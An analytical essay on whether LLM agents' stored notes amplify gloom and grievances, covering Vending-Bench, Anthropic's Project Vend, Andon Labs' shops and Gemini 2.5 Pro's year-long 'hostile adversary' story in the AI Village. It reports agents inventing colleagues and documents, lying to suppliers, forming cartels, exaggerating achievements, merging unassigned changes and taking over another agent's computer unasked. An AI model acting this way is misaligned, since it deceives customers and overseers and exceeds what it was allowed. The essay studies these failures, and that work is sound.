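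A note the agent never rereads can still affect it for a while. The text the agent wrote is part of its history, so it stays in the context window until 30,000 newer tokens push it out. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing summaries may help the model reason. Similarly, writing a comment about a bad day could make the agent more negative over the next few days. But this effect would come from the comment being in recent context, so it would be the same if the scratchpad saved nothing.

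Vending-Bench also examines whether the agents broke down because their context windows had filled up. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window filled, and Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day sales stopped and the average day the window filled was only 0.167.

That low figure depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and took 111 days to fill its window. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. But a high correlation wouldn't show that full windows cause breakdowns either, because an agent that gets through more simulated days per message will take more days both to fill its window and to break down. The long gaps between the two events are better evidence. A full window stays the same size, so fullness alone can't explain why Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its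 window filled and then stopped, although it could have raised the risk of a breakdown on each of those days.

Backlund later put more emphasis on full context windows. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 interview with both researchers, he recalls that the project's main lesson was that very full windows more or less crashed the models. One of the interviewers suggests that the agent tries to quit, sees the charge again, and has soon seen it thirty times. This explanation fits the FBI run better.

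The experiments on memory size do little to settle this. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger windows did worse. This could be because a larger window keeps an agent's mistakes in view for longer, but models of that period also handled long text badly in general. The experiments measured business results, not mood. They also varied the window size without changing the stored notes, and the agents used their note-taking tools about equally at all three sizes.

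In Sonnet's case, the evidence still favours recent context over stored notes as the explanation. Its alarmed emails were in its context at every step, but it would have seen its diary only by retrieving it, which it apparently never did. This conclusion doesn't extend to the Village, where agents can't avoid reading their notes.

### Two days in the life of Claudius

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the agent that ran it for about a month, which was based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius. Claudius talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service, and had tools for writing notes and checking them later. According to Latent Space, the developers reused almost all of the Vending-Bench code,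 so Claudius probably had the same sliding window.

The Project Vend agent's instructions described it as "a digital agent", but also made it the owner of the machine and gave it a name and a home office. The published account of its identity crisis gives times only as parts of the day.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 March, afternoon | Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who did not exist. A real employee pointed this out, and Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". |
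| Overnight | Claudius claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons in the television series. It began to write as though it were human. |
| 1 April, morning | Claudius promised to deliver products in person, in a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't do this. Claudius became alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. |
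| Later | Claudius realised that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting with security, which never took place, at which it learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. It told employees this and went back to work. |

The agent's claims build on one another. Its claim to have signed a contract in person implied that it had a body, which it would need to wear a blazer and carry a delivery. The sequence took about a day, and the agent could have built each claim on the last using only the conversation. Stored notes aren't needed to explain anything in Anthropic's account until the end.

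Both outbursts came straight after someone corrected Claudius. It made the threat after the employee's remark about Sarah, and it emailed security after people objected to its claim about the blazer. The corrections were right, and without them the confusion might have lasted longer. But they also contradicted the agent's story, which it at first defended.

Anthropic describes only one entry from Claudius's notes, and it comes from the recovery. The entry was false, but it gave Claudius an account in which it was an AI and its odd claims had an innocent explanation. In the toy model, a note like this would have a negative g. The entry may not have caused the recovery, though. Claudius had already noticed the date, and it also repeated the explanation to employees, so the note could be a by-product of a change already under way. Nobody has reported testing this by rerunning the agent with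 and without the entry, and Backlund recalls that the early code made agents hard to restart.

Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered. It also says that parts of the setup were deceptive. For example, Claudius was told it was using email when it was using Slack, and Andon Labs acted as its wholesaler without saying so. An agent in that position would be right to suspect that something was wrong, even though Claudius invented Sarah and the blazer.

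If Claudius reread the entry in later weeks, it would have found a correct description of what it was but a wrong explanation for its confusion, much like the Fine-tuned Leader's "Mirror Loop Incident". It would also have read that people at Anthropic had secretly altered it for fun. An agent could easily turn that into a grievance, but the published account mentions no sign that Claudius did.

### Phase two: cheerful spirals and a payment apocalypse

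The December instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had revised instructions, a customer database, a web browser and a tool for setting itself reminders. It worked with two other agents, Clothius, which designed merchandise, and Seymour Cash, which served as chief executive. The account doesn't mention Claudius claiming to be human again. Because the model, the instructions and the tools all changed, we can't tell which change explains the difference.

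The closest thing to an identity problem concerned someone other than Claudius. While staff were voting on a name for the new chief executive, one of them persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. The same person then proposed changing that name to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one. It announced that Mihir had been elected to the job, and the organisers had to undo this. The mix-up was Claudius's own, but it followed deliberate manipulation by staff, whereas the story about Sarah was unprompted.

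The agents' language still escalated, but often in a happy direction. Staff sometimes arrived to find that Claudius and Seymour Cash had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". One of their messages celebrates a session of nearly thirteen hours and lists "27 notes chronicling ultimate journey" among its achievements. Joyful text isn't rumination-like amplification as defined here, but the same process may have produced it. In Latent Space, Petersson suggests that after hours of conversation the context fills with the agents' own words instead of outside information, and the models drift towards tendencies from their training. Both agents ran on the same model, so neither was likely to counter the other's drift. Anthropic eventually reduced the night-time talk with firmer prompts.

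The same habit could turn into catastrophizing when something went wrong. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven real vending machines and a chief executive agent built on Claude Sonnet 4. Customers wanted refunds, which only Andon's staff could pay, and the staff were slow to answer. After a little over 30 minutes, the agent was writing in capitals about a "NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE" and the permanent destruction of its "empire". It also created many notes and tasks in the same style, which the report calls practically meaningless.

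This is the best evidence from the shops that an agent's mood can get into its notes, so k in the toy model was clearly above zero. The value of g is unknown, because the report does not cover whether the agent read the notes back or how they affected its tone. Andon attributes the escalation to models responding to themselves and to other models. The agents consistently used wilder language with each other than with customers, which suggests that audience matters as well as mood. In extreme cases the agents stopped using their tools efficiently, which would give them more failures to write about.

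The scaffold prompted the agents every day to reflect on their goals and actions. It also let them write notes that they were told no one else could see, although Andon monitored these too. One would expect any hidden grievances to appear there. The report's examples include flattery, invented colleagues and a fabricated inspection document, but no secret resentment.

### Calmer agents in 2026

Nobody seems to have systematically measured the agents' mood in the newer shop runs. *AutoVend* (2026), which reviews tests of this kind, notes that they mainly measure a business's accumulated economic results. Most of the evidence about the agents' tone comes from the developers' own reading of the logs, which they used models to search because there were so many.

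Backlund says in the Latent Space interview that models now survive Vending-Bench 2's full simulated year every time, and he agrees with an interviewer that later models have much less trouble with breakdowns. The benchmark is harder than the original in some ways, since Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists hostile suppliers and delays among its additions. But the developers had also improved the scaffold, so the improvement may not come from the models alone.

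A closer comparison comes from Andon's test of an older Claude model in charge of a robot that looked like a vacuum cleaner. When the robot's charger stopped working and its battery ran down, the model wrote about an existential crisis and composed a musical about its docking problems. Petersson says that the team tried to reproduce this with later models, which reacted in a similar way but much less strongly. Since the situation was roughly the same, the milder reaction probably came from the change of model.

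The newer agents worry their developers for other reasons. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes agents that lied to suppliers and formed price cartels. Claude Fable considered skipping a refund, reasoning that the customer was simulated. These agents were calm, so a frustration score would miss this behavior. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better, but *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* attributes this to a fear of bad consequences, since the model turned down one cartel as "risky and probably against the rules". "Fear" here refers to the model's reason for acting, and the quoted reasoning is calm.

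Some irritation remains. Backlund describes a recent exchange in which Seymour Cash ordered Claudius not to buy an item. Claudius was already at the checkout and hadn't read the message, so it cheerfully reported the purchase. Seymour Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders and that they would have to discuss its job. A grievance might begin with a running count of offences like this one. Backlund doesn't say whether Seymour Cash got the count from Slack, got it from notes or made it up.

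Andon's most ambitious shop is a store in San Francisco that a Claude-based agent called Luna runs with human employees. Published accounts describe Luna neglecting and muddling its notes, but they don't report any gloom. Luna lost track of its scheduling tools and began keeping a schedule in its own files, which became disorganized. It then closed the store at weekends, even though it had scheduled people to work, and explained that this gave the team a break. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. A rule in an agent's notes has no effect if the agent never rereads it, and the same would be true of a complaint.

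Petersson also ran a small identity test on the agents from Luna's store. Just before going on stage for the talk, Petersson copied them, then started the copy in a simulation in front of the audience and asked whether it thought it was in one. The copy replied that it was an AI running a very real store. It was right that it was an AI, unlike Claudius in the blazer episode, but it didn't recognize that it was in a simulation.

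Such copies keep the agent's real history up to a chosen moment and simulate everything after it. Andon has used them to test several models with the same history. At one of its AI-run radio stations, a Gemini model had played a song associated with Nazi marches after a listener asked for it. Andon replayed the request 25 times with each model from that point. Grok 4.3 complied over 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. An inherited history evidently doesn't by itself determine what a model does next. Researchers could also use such copies to test a single model with and without a bitter note in its history, a comparison that nobody made for the meltdowns of 2025.

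## Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village: a grievance carried for more than a year

The AI Village puts an agent's notes into its prompt before every action, so Gemini 2.5 Pro was repeatedly exposed to its own notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, never opened its diary, so the diary could hardly have upset it. Gemini 2.5 Pro joined the Village on 24 April 2025. Fourteen months later, it was trying to publish a manifesto about a hostile intelligence inside its computer.

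The best accounts of those months come from the Village's staff, who can check a complaint against the agent's screen. Kozobarich and Horwitz, the two outside observers, watched for many hours, but their essay collects striking moments and gives few dates. Much of the rest comes from AI Digest's timeline, where a language model writes the summaries. AI Digest warns in its dataset notes that the model writes such summaries without seeing inside the computer sessions. This is a serious limitation because most of the disputes are about what happened on the screen.

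### From lockouts to a plea for help

Gemini's early troubles may have been partly real. According to AI Digest's timeline, a lockout kept it from participating for two days in May 2025. In June, it tweeted its own password while looking for technical support, and Twitter suspended it. It then spent three days working through Firefox's source code until it fixed a problem with its interface. If the timeline is right, Gemini correctly blamed the software at least once.

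On 26 June the organisers asked each agent to open a merchandise store and make as much profit as it could. AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* is Gemini's account of the contest, with corrections from the staff.

| Gemini's account | The staff's correction |
|---|---|
| A bug in Firefox's password manager blocked the signup form | The password manager was innocent |
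| The "Publish" button stopped responding, and a drawing program kept opening | Most of the "bugs" were misclicks and wrongly filled fields |
| The terminal broke | The software behind the terminal did have a fault at one point |
| A glitch in Gmail stopped it from asking for help | It had already emailed the help desk and ignored the reply |
| It was still racing to list its T-shirt with a day left | Its store was up 13 days before the end, and the T-shirt 5 days before |

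On 9 July Gemini published its plea on Telegraph, a site where anyone can post a page. Carrigan's *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs* reproduces a long passage. Gemini wrote that it was "paralyzed" and losing because of "a fundamentally broken environment", not for lack of effort. Carrigan warns readers not to treat such a text as an accurate account of a failure or as a sign of inner desperation. The plea was certainly inaccurate, since by the staff's dates the store had been up for about a week, and an agent whose terminal and browser had both failed could hardly have published a web page. But Gemini had not yet managed to add a product. The next day a staff member found that it was misusing the tool that locates buttons on the screen, and restarted its computer. The T-shirt went up soon afterwards.

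The contents of the agent's memory that month are known only second-hand. Tekofsky, a staff member, writes in the review *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Gemini logged repeated interface errors in its memory and therefore expected its next misclick to be a system bug too. This is the staff's clearest statement that the notes contributed to the complaint. But Tekofsky reports no test of this claim and asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same habit.

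In its account of the contest, Gemini accepts the correction but keeps the grievance. It repeats the staff's diagnosis and calls the experience humbling, but in the same paragraph it mentions "more bugs on other platforms", and it ends by wondering whether to donate its $22 profit to a project for browser stability. The timeline's summariser seems to have accepted the complaints as fact, since it reports that Gemini never listed a product, even though Gemini had four orders.

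### The bug catalogue

In the late summer of 2025, several agents began documenting bugs in weeks meant for debates or free projects. Gemini led at least one of these efforts, which lasted a week and produced a list of 26 bugs, according to a guest post for AI Digest by Kozobarich and Horwitz. Gemini gave its bugs names such as "Schrodinger's Repository" and "The Seven Layers of Validation Hell", and attributed its troubles to "systemic hostility" and "adaptive security barriers".

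In one case, Gemini tried to click a chat icon that did not exist, and the click opened the calculator. This became the "chat-to-calculator bug". Gemini also reported receiving messages through the imaginary chat, while using the real chat to tell its colleagues it couldn't reach them.

People kept correcting Gemini after the restart in July. During September's debate week, Adam Binksmith, the Village's director, repeatedly told the agents to leave the bugs alone. At the end of that month the organisers asked the agents to help one another with recurring problems. According to AI Digest's *Give each other therapy*, Gemini admitted that it diagnosed faults in the platform when it could have looked for workarounds. On 6 October Binksmith wrote to all the agents, saying the bugs were "not real" and asking them to stop tracking them. That same week, according to AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!*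 (2025), Gemini mistook a pop-up window in Gmail for another bug.

Some of that week's obstacles sound real. Gemini was building a news tool, and the summary lists a missing piece of software and a company policy that blocked one kind of login. Binksmith was right about most of the reports, but "not real" was too sweeping, because Gemini had already run into one real fault in its terminal. An agent looking for reasons to distrust the staff could have treated that overstatement as one.

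### The "Day 252 Operational Reset"

Binksmith intervened again in December, and this time Kozobarich and Horwitz quote from the agent's stored memory. Gemini recorded the event as "The Day 252 Operational Reset: The Great Misinterpretation" (Day 252 was 9 December 2025), a title as grand as the names it had given the bugs. The entry fully retracts its earlier claims, describing the "Atlas of Friction", the "Systemic Quarantine" and the other named failures as "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes".

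The complaints resumed within ten days. From 15 to 19 December the agents held a chess tournament on the website Lichess. According to AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*, they constantly blamed the site when they had clicked the wrong square or misread the board. Most of them eventually stopped clicking and sent their moves as typed commands, which worked at once. On the first day, Gemini had created an access token so that a colleague could do this, but the token was invalid.

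On the last day Gemini emailed the help desk about "game-breaking bugs", and the staff replied that it should do its best with workarounds. Gemini called their behaviour "deeply disappointing", withdrew and appointed itself the tournament's historian. When Claude Opus 4.5 reached 91 moves by typed command, Gemini described the total as an "irrefutable monument to the platform's complete collapse". The description had some basis, because the agents had switched to typed commands after clicking failed. But an agent that interpreted the situation differently would have copied the method.

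The relapse is evidence that something besides the old complaints in the notes was producing new ones, since a memory that called those complaints mistakes should otherwise have weakened the grievance for longer than ten days. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Village notes normally accumulate, and older entries that treated the bugs as real may still have been there beside the retraction. The retraction may also have been there and had no effect. In May 2026, when the agents reviewed their own note-keeping, Claude Opus 4.7 found that it had broken a rule in its memory against sending duplicate messages. AI Digest quotes its explanation that "rules in memory don't run themselves". "Check whether you misclicked" is a rule of this kind, since the agent has to stop and apply it, whereas the agent can use "The platform is hostile" to explain whatever has just gone wrong without checking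 anything.

### From bugs to an adversary

By May 2026 Gemini was describing its problems as attacks. Between 18 and 22 May, while the other agents made videos, it spent four days fighting what it called "active sabotage" of its tools. AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026) reports that an administrator eventually traced the problem to a fixable error in the tool that runs Gemini's typed commands. Gemini was right that the tool was faulty but wrong that someone had sabotaged it.

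Three days later it reported a "Filesystem Write Revocation attack" and said it was "completely blocked from making progress". The model-written timeline describes this as almost certainly an ordinary disk problem. That is the most likely explanation, but nobody reports having checked.

In mid-June the agents' task was to play text adventure games. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), Gemini spent the week before 22 June documenting 58 "systemic hostile attacks" and did not officially play its game. It also tried to install Hyphanet, a network designed to resist censorship, so that it could publish what it called "the Manifesto". When the installation failed, it blamed a "Total System Lockdown". It wrote "The watch is unbroken" in several of its messages.

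In their post, AI Village staff quote Gemini's "Hostile Environment Manifesto" as offering "irrefutable proof" of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". Gemini also built a simulation in which visitors could experience the alleged siege. It is unclear what went wrong on Gemini's computer that week, but the network worked when other agents tested it on 22 June, at the start of the staff's intervention. The timeline's accounts of May and June quote Gemini's posts, not its stored notes.

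In its July 2025 plea for help, Gemini wrote to the staff as if they would rescue it once they knew about its situation. When it wrote its manifesto in June 2026, it was looking for a way to publish that no one could block. In a later post, AI Village described the earlier state as "despair" and the later one as "beleaguered". Gemini was already writing about "systemic hostility" in 2025, so the idea of an enemy wasn't new, even though the change looks like an escalation.

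### What the notes can explain

The slogan "the watch is unbroken" is the best evidence that stored text carried the story across resets. On 22 June a colleague told Gemini that this had been its phrase for weeks. AI Digest counts an average of 176 computer actions an hour for Gemini over its whole time in the Village. With a reset about every 40 actions and a four-hour day, that comes to roughly 18 resets a day, or nearly 90 a week. The phrase had therefore outlasted well over a hundred resets. No model would invent the same odd sentence after each one, so something outside the model must have preserved it.

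Gemini's memory is the obvious candidate for what preserved the slogan, but Gemini also had files on its computer and a tool for searching the chat, and its colleagues sometimes quoted the slogan back to it. Anyone with the dataset could check which came first by searching the stored memories for the slogan by date.

Other repeated phrases are weaker evidence. Gemini wrote of "cascading failure" in its July 2025 plea, and later that year it published two Substack posts called "Anatomy of a Cascading Failure". Engineers often use that expression, so a copy of Gemini with blank notes might well use it too. The accounts from May and June 2026 return to the idea of a hostile environment, but they use a new set of bug names and none of those quoted from 2025. Apparently, Gemini either dropped the old names when it shortened its notes or built a similar story twice.

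That matters for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro carried one grievance for over a year. A complaint that appears in every month's notes needs a different explanation from one that lapses and starts again whenever a tool breaks. The dated corrections and relapses of 2025 look more like a recurring complaint, while the slogan of 2026 looks like a continuous one.

Even the slogan shows only that stored text preserved the story, not that rereading it amplified Gemini's complaints. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) includes the kind of test missing here. Its agents built block towers and wrote what they learned in memory files. One agent had recorded the false belief that towers must be thrown rather than placed, and it built significantly taller towers after the researchers erased every mention of that belief. The study measured height, not mood, but researchers could erase a sentence about a hostile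 adversary in the same way.

### Explanations that need no notes

Gemini's failures alone could have led to this many complaints. It reported 58 attacks in a 20-hour week, or about three an hour. At 176 actions an hour, it would reach that number if fewer than 2% of its actions failed and it reported each failure as an attack. Tekofsky notes that models of early 2025 were weak at clicking and typing on a normal desktop. Newer models are better at this, but the agent in the Village was still running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI Village's staff observe that it struggles with easy tasks as well as hard ones, and suggest that being a persistent agent may itself be an impossible task for it. On this account, the complaints lasted because the failures did. But a failed click doesn't suggest an intelligent adversary, so the failures explain the number of complaints much better than their content.

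The model's temperament explains much of the intensity. Ordinary users, including some quoted by Futurism, got similar outbursts from Gemini without months of notes. In the Village, Gemini also sometimes blamed itself. When it couldn't stop repeating a chat message, it wrote that "the compulsion's subconscious nature is profound". Temperament explains less well why it so often blamed the platform, since Gemini models elsewhere mostly blamed themselves.

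The agent's displayed thoughts are weak evidence about its temperament. During one contest, it used the chat to congratulate the leading agents, who were "smug bastards" in its displayed thoughts. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model writes these thoughts, partly because they contain reminders such as "the user wants me to be Gemini 2.5 today". The insult may be that model's prediction of how Gemini would think. If the scaffold also puts the displayed thoughts back into the prompt, Gemini has been reading another model's account of its mood.

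Recent chat explains the shorter loops. When something blocked Gemini, it would post nearly the same "I will wait…" message hundreds of times, such as "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait." Each copy was presumably still in its context when it wrote the next. But a reset clears the agent's own messages from that context, so recent chat can explain an hour of repetition much more easily than a slogan that lasted weeks.

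Some goals also encouraged complaints. For the therapy week, the organisers asked agents to discuss their recurring issues, and an agent that had taken on finding bugs would naturally look for more. Emailing the help desk or publishing a plea could also bring human attention. But the heaviest cataloguing happened when the organisers had asked for debates, and the alleged attacks of 2026 came in weeks devoted to making videos, improving memory and playing games. The organisers also discouraged bug reports for much of this time, so the goals can't have been the main cause.

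I think the model kept running into failures and reacted strongly to them, and stored text gave it a particular story to tell about them. This reading fits every stage of the history.

### The other agents on the same scaffold

Many of the other agents also blamed the platform. In the therapy week o3, an OpenAI model, admitted that it reflexively blamed bugs before trying simpler checks. During the chess tournament Claude Opus 4.5 spent 28 consecutive sessions clicking without making a move. It then created a token, switched to typed commands and carried on playing. GPT-5 arguably had the worst week, because its login emails never arrived and it never played a game. Yet in the published account only Gemini withdrew and wrote a history of the platform's collapse.

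Other models had different long-running problems. o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and spent weeks on spreadsheets that nobody had asked for, one of which had 856 rows, according to AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*. Claude agents exaggerated their achievements and made up partnerships with charities in their emails. All of these models constantly reread their notes, so having such notes is not enough to produce a persecution story.

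Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the best comparison because it took part in the first fundraising campaign and was still in the Village in December 2025. It had at least as much time as Gemini to fill its memory with complaints, yet Tekofsky describes it as the Village's reliable baseline. Keeping notes for a long time therefore does not make every agent bitter.

The comparison can't separate the effect of Gemini's temperament from the effect of its notes. As Tekofsky points out, the Village has only one instance of each model, with one memory. Claude differs from Gemini in its training, its stored memories and its skill at using a mouse, so any of these could explain why Claude stayed calm. A second Gemini 2.5 Pro with an empty memory would have been a far more informative comparison than other models.

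Gemini 3 Pro is the closest thing to a second copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but accounts of its behavior differ. Tekofsky writes that it persists through setbacks without expressing distress. Kozobarich and Horwitz found it deeply suspicious, and quote its claim that the Village "evolves specific resistances" to its work. Both accounts could be right, since an agent can calmly describe its surroundings as hostile. If so, the two generations share the suspicion but not the despair, which points to something in their training. But Gemini 3 Pro also worked in a chat with the author of the bug catalogue, so it may have picked up the suspicion there.

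### How one agent's complaint becomes another's evidence

Kozobarich and Horwitz report that the Claudes, usually the steadiest agents in the Village, gradually stopped trusting tools that worked. The Geminis spoke with authority about faults such as "The Phantom Edit Desynchronization", and the Claudes began to give up on tasks they could have done. At various times agents decided that the administrators were gaslighting them, and they once agreed that the staff had not spoken to them for two months. Tekofsky similarly writes that Gemini 2.5 Pro's claims about broken interfaces led other agents to doubt their own computers.

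The claim that the staff had been silent for two months would have been easy to disprove. The staff announced a new goal in the chat every one to four weeks, so the agents were probably working on one of these goals while they complained that the staff never wrote. The two observers do not say who first made the claim or whether any agent had it in its notes.

A complaint can spread from one agent's notes to another's. Suppose Gemini posts that the editor is losing its changes. A Claude agent reads this, and an hour later it misclicks and loses a change of its own. Without Gemini's message, it might have tried again, but now it replies that it has seen the same bug. At the end of its session, Claude writes in its notes that two agents have confirmed the bug. Gemini reads the reply and writes the same in its own notes. Both agents start their next sessions with a record of independent confirmation,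 although Claude only called its mistake a bug because of Gemini's report.

The error is counting one piece of evidence several times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent sees a one in five chance that the platform is broken (odds of 1 to 4), and that each independent report of a fault triples the odds. One report raises the chance to 43%, and three raise it to 87%. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the chance should stay at 43%. An agent that could see the whole chat might notice the repetition, but an agent with only the note "confirmed by three agents" could not.

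An agent can store a colleague's false claim next to the fact that contradicts it. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a memory in which Claude Opus had noted both Claude Sonnet 4.5's claim that others supported their project and a rejection that Opus knew about, and calls this doublethink. So a Claude agent could have had evidence in its notes that its tools worked and still have repeated Gemini's complaint.

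False beliefs also spread in the Village without any grievance. When o3 announced its imaginary contact list, every agent accepted it, and they wasted more than eight hours. Tekofsky attributes this to sycophantic agreement, which would spread a complaint just as easily. Gemini's dramatic style may have made its reports more memorable, but agents this ready to agree don't need much persuading.

It is uncertain how much of the Claudes' distrust came from Gemini, because they also misclicked and could have reached the same conclusion alone. The invented names offer a way to find out. A Claude agent might decide for itself that the editor loses changes, but it would be unlikely to come up with the name "The Phantom Edit Desynchronization". A researcher could find where each name first appears in every agent's stored memory, then check whether that agent attempted fewer tasks afterwards. If the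 Claudes were already giving up at the same rate before the name appeared, the claim that they caught their distrust from Gemini would be mostly wrong.

Claude agents can also develop suspicions that have no apparent link to Gemini. In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, the observer floomf2653 describes an incident from August 2026, when someone sent Claude Opus 4.5 an offer to pay off the interest on a loan. The agent called this "another Pattern 14 social engineering attempt", meaning a trick to manipulate it. It then looked at messages it had sent the same person earlier, did not remember sending them, and wondered whether someone had hacked it. A reset would explain the gap in its memory, and because the agent referred to the pattern by number, it seems to have kept a list of threats that survived the reset.

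## Attempts to break the cycle

An operator who wants an agent to stop complaining can fix whatever it complains about, correct its beliefs, retrain the model or change the notes. The AI Village's staff have mostly relied on the first two. In July 2025 they restarted Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer and talked to the model until its tone improved. By June 2026 Gemini was writing about a hostile adversary, and the staff asked the other agents to help.

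### The afternoon of 22 June

The staff's message gave the other agents remote access to Gemini's computer and asked them to "remain true to what you think is logical and real". That request was a sensible precaution, because Village agents easily agree with one another and could have joined the hunt for the adversary. According to AI Digest's summary, which a language model wrote, fifteen agents turned up.

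Gemini took them for reinforcements. It asked for help against a "system-level network blockade" and searched the web for "iptables gui frontend", a graphical program for controlling its firewall. The search returned results, which was evidence that the network worked. Gemini took the results as further proof of the blockade, concluding that the adversary filtered by keyword and that a specific enough query had slipped through.

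AI Village describes how other models tried to help Gemini. Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6 suggested that Gemini might be wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 talked like a therapist, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told Gemini bluntly that the siege was in its head, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took over the other Gemini's computer without asking. Opus 4.8 then noticed that they were ganging up on Gemini and proposed that everyone wait. Gemini replied that it would prove its case with Firestarter, a long-abandoned firewall program, and repeated that the watch was unbroken. When GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8 objected, Gemini agreed that starting with Firestarter would be "unscientific and potentially uncooperative".

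It instead ran curl, which fetches a web page, and apt-get with a simulation option, which rehearses installing a program without installing anything. Both commands succeeded. GPT-5.4 separately found that the download page for Hyphanet, the network Gemini wanted to install, loaded normally. Gemini wrote that the results "conclusively" disproved the blockade and that it was "formally retracting" its "hostile adversary" framework.

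The curl result was good evidence. The simulated installation was much weaker evidence, because it uses package lists already on the computer and can succeed without a network. Gemini also retracted more than the tests had disproved, since a working connection rules out a blockade but doesn't explain all 58 attacks that Gemini had logged the week before.

Gemini may therefore have been yielding to the group as well as to the evidence. AI Digest found that it agreed to 96% of the 450 requests other agents made of it. But it had resisted fifteen other agents until the commands ran. Two reruns could separate these explanations, one where Gemini runs the tests alone and one where it hears the arguments but runs no tests.

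In *When LLMs give each other therapy*, Carrigan agrees with sceptics that the models learned this therapeutic style of talk from their training data, but thinks this doesn't explain why they used it in this way at that moment. The talk seems to have helped mainly by getting Gemini to run the commands.

### Nine minutes, an hour or three hours

AI Village puts the breakthrough at nine minutes. AI Digest's summary gives about three hours for the whole change, but its time stamps seem to imply about an hour.

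| Time stamp | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:00 | The staff post the new goal |
| 17:04 | The agents dispute the siege, and the tests and retraction follow |
| 17:21 | The Hyphanet installer runs without trouble |
| 17:36 | Hyphanet is running and has connected to two peers |

The staff probably posted the goal an hour before the agents started work. According to Binksmith, the agents worked from 10am to 2pm Pacific time in that period, which is 17:00 to 21:00 UTC in summer. Timestamps from other Village days also begin at about 17:00. Nine minutes of work would then end at 17:09, which fits the entry stamped 17:04. The three hours run until Gemini had installed Hyphanet and published on it. This timeline is a reconstruction, but it makes all three figures consistent.

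After claiming for weeks that someone was interfering with its computer, Gemini gave up that belief but still wanted to install Hyphanet. Its colleagues helped, but several of them typed into its terminal at once, which garbled the commands. Their interference was real but accidental, and the published accounts do not mention Gemini reviving its theory. It used Hyphanet to publish a page called "A New Doctrine", which recorded its retraction.

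Not all of the help was useful. DeepSeek-V3.2 offered to write Gemini "a manifesto about The Unbroken Watch", and Sonnet 4.6 had to object.

### How long the correction lasted

Gemini's memory contained the full correction at the end of the day and again a week later, according to AI Village. At the rate estimated earlier, the correction had survived nearly 90 resets by then. The staff wrote that "instead of everything being a delusion, everything is now a bug." They also found Gemini in a better mood and willing to work on the Village's goals again, though no better at them.

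AI Digest's profile from November 2026 says the retraction "didn't hold for long". A language model wrote the profile too, and it gives no date or example for the relapse. Both accounts could be right, because a correction can stay in an agent's memory while the agent goes on blaming its tools. The correction may also have been dropped in a later rewrite. Anyone with the stored memories from July onwards could check whether it was still there.

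The profile's examples from the autumn are milder than the June attacks. Gemini twice panicked that all its code repositories had vanished because it had misread a command. It reported that a website's search was "completely broken", then conceded that its testing method was flawed. It also announced that an "unauthorized" serial had appeared, which turned out to be its own work. In each case Gemini still assumed someone was at fault before checking, but it backed down when colleagues showed it the logs.

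From 6 July, Gemini's work also changed to mostly writing fiction and poetry, with Claude Opus 4.8 as its publisher. Its command line was broken for part of that time, so it pasted chapters into the chat and described this workaround as a virtue. In June it might well have called the same fault an attack. But writing suited Gemini better than clicking did, and Claude was handling the tools, so easier work may explain the calmer months better than the correction does.

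The memory that AI Digest published in November opens with Gemini's name and its new role as an engineer, followed by "a story of transformation forged in public failure". Gemini had submitted four consecutive changes to a shared project, and all four had failed and held up the team. Project leaders then required it to work with another agent, Gemini 4 Argon, which would review its changes. Gemini blames the failures on its "initial overconfidence" and credits its colleagues with the correction. The opening mentions no adversary, but the style is as grand as ever, and Gemini calls the review a "crucible".

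Gemini's behaviour improved little after its notes changed. During the same project, it merged changes that no one had assigned to it and approved one after checking three of its twelve items. When told to stop, it promised "disciplined, silent inaction", then acted on a go-ahead meant for another agent. The new account in its notes could also make it more self-critical, since Gemini models outside the Village tend to blame themselves and this agent now reads about its public failure before every action. Whether this has happened is unknown.

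### A week of therapy

In the last week of September 2025, the staff asked the agents to give one another therapy for their recurring problems. Each agent named a bad habit and a "nudge" that the others could use when they saw it. AI Digest's model-written summary describes several nudges that worked immediately.

Grok 4 pressed the Enter key more than 20 times without effect until Claude Opus 4.1 told it to click a button instead. Over 17 minutes, Gemini posted eleven identical messages about waiting for GPT-5. It stopped after Opus 4.1 asked it what simple action it could take instead of waiting. The agents also agreed on a "2-action rule" of trying something else whenever an action had failed twice with the same result.

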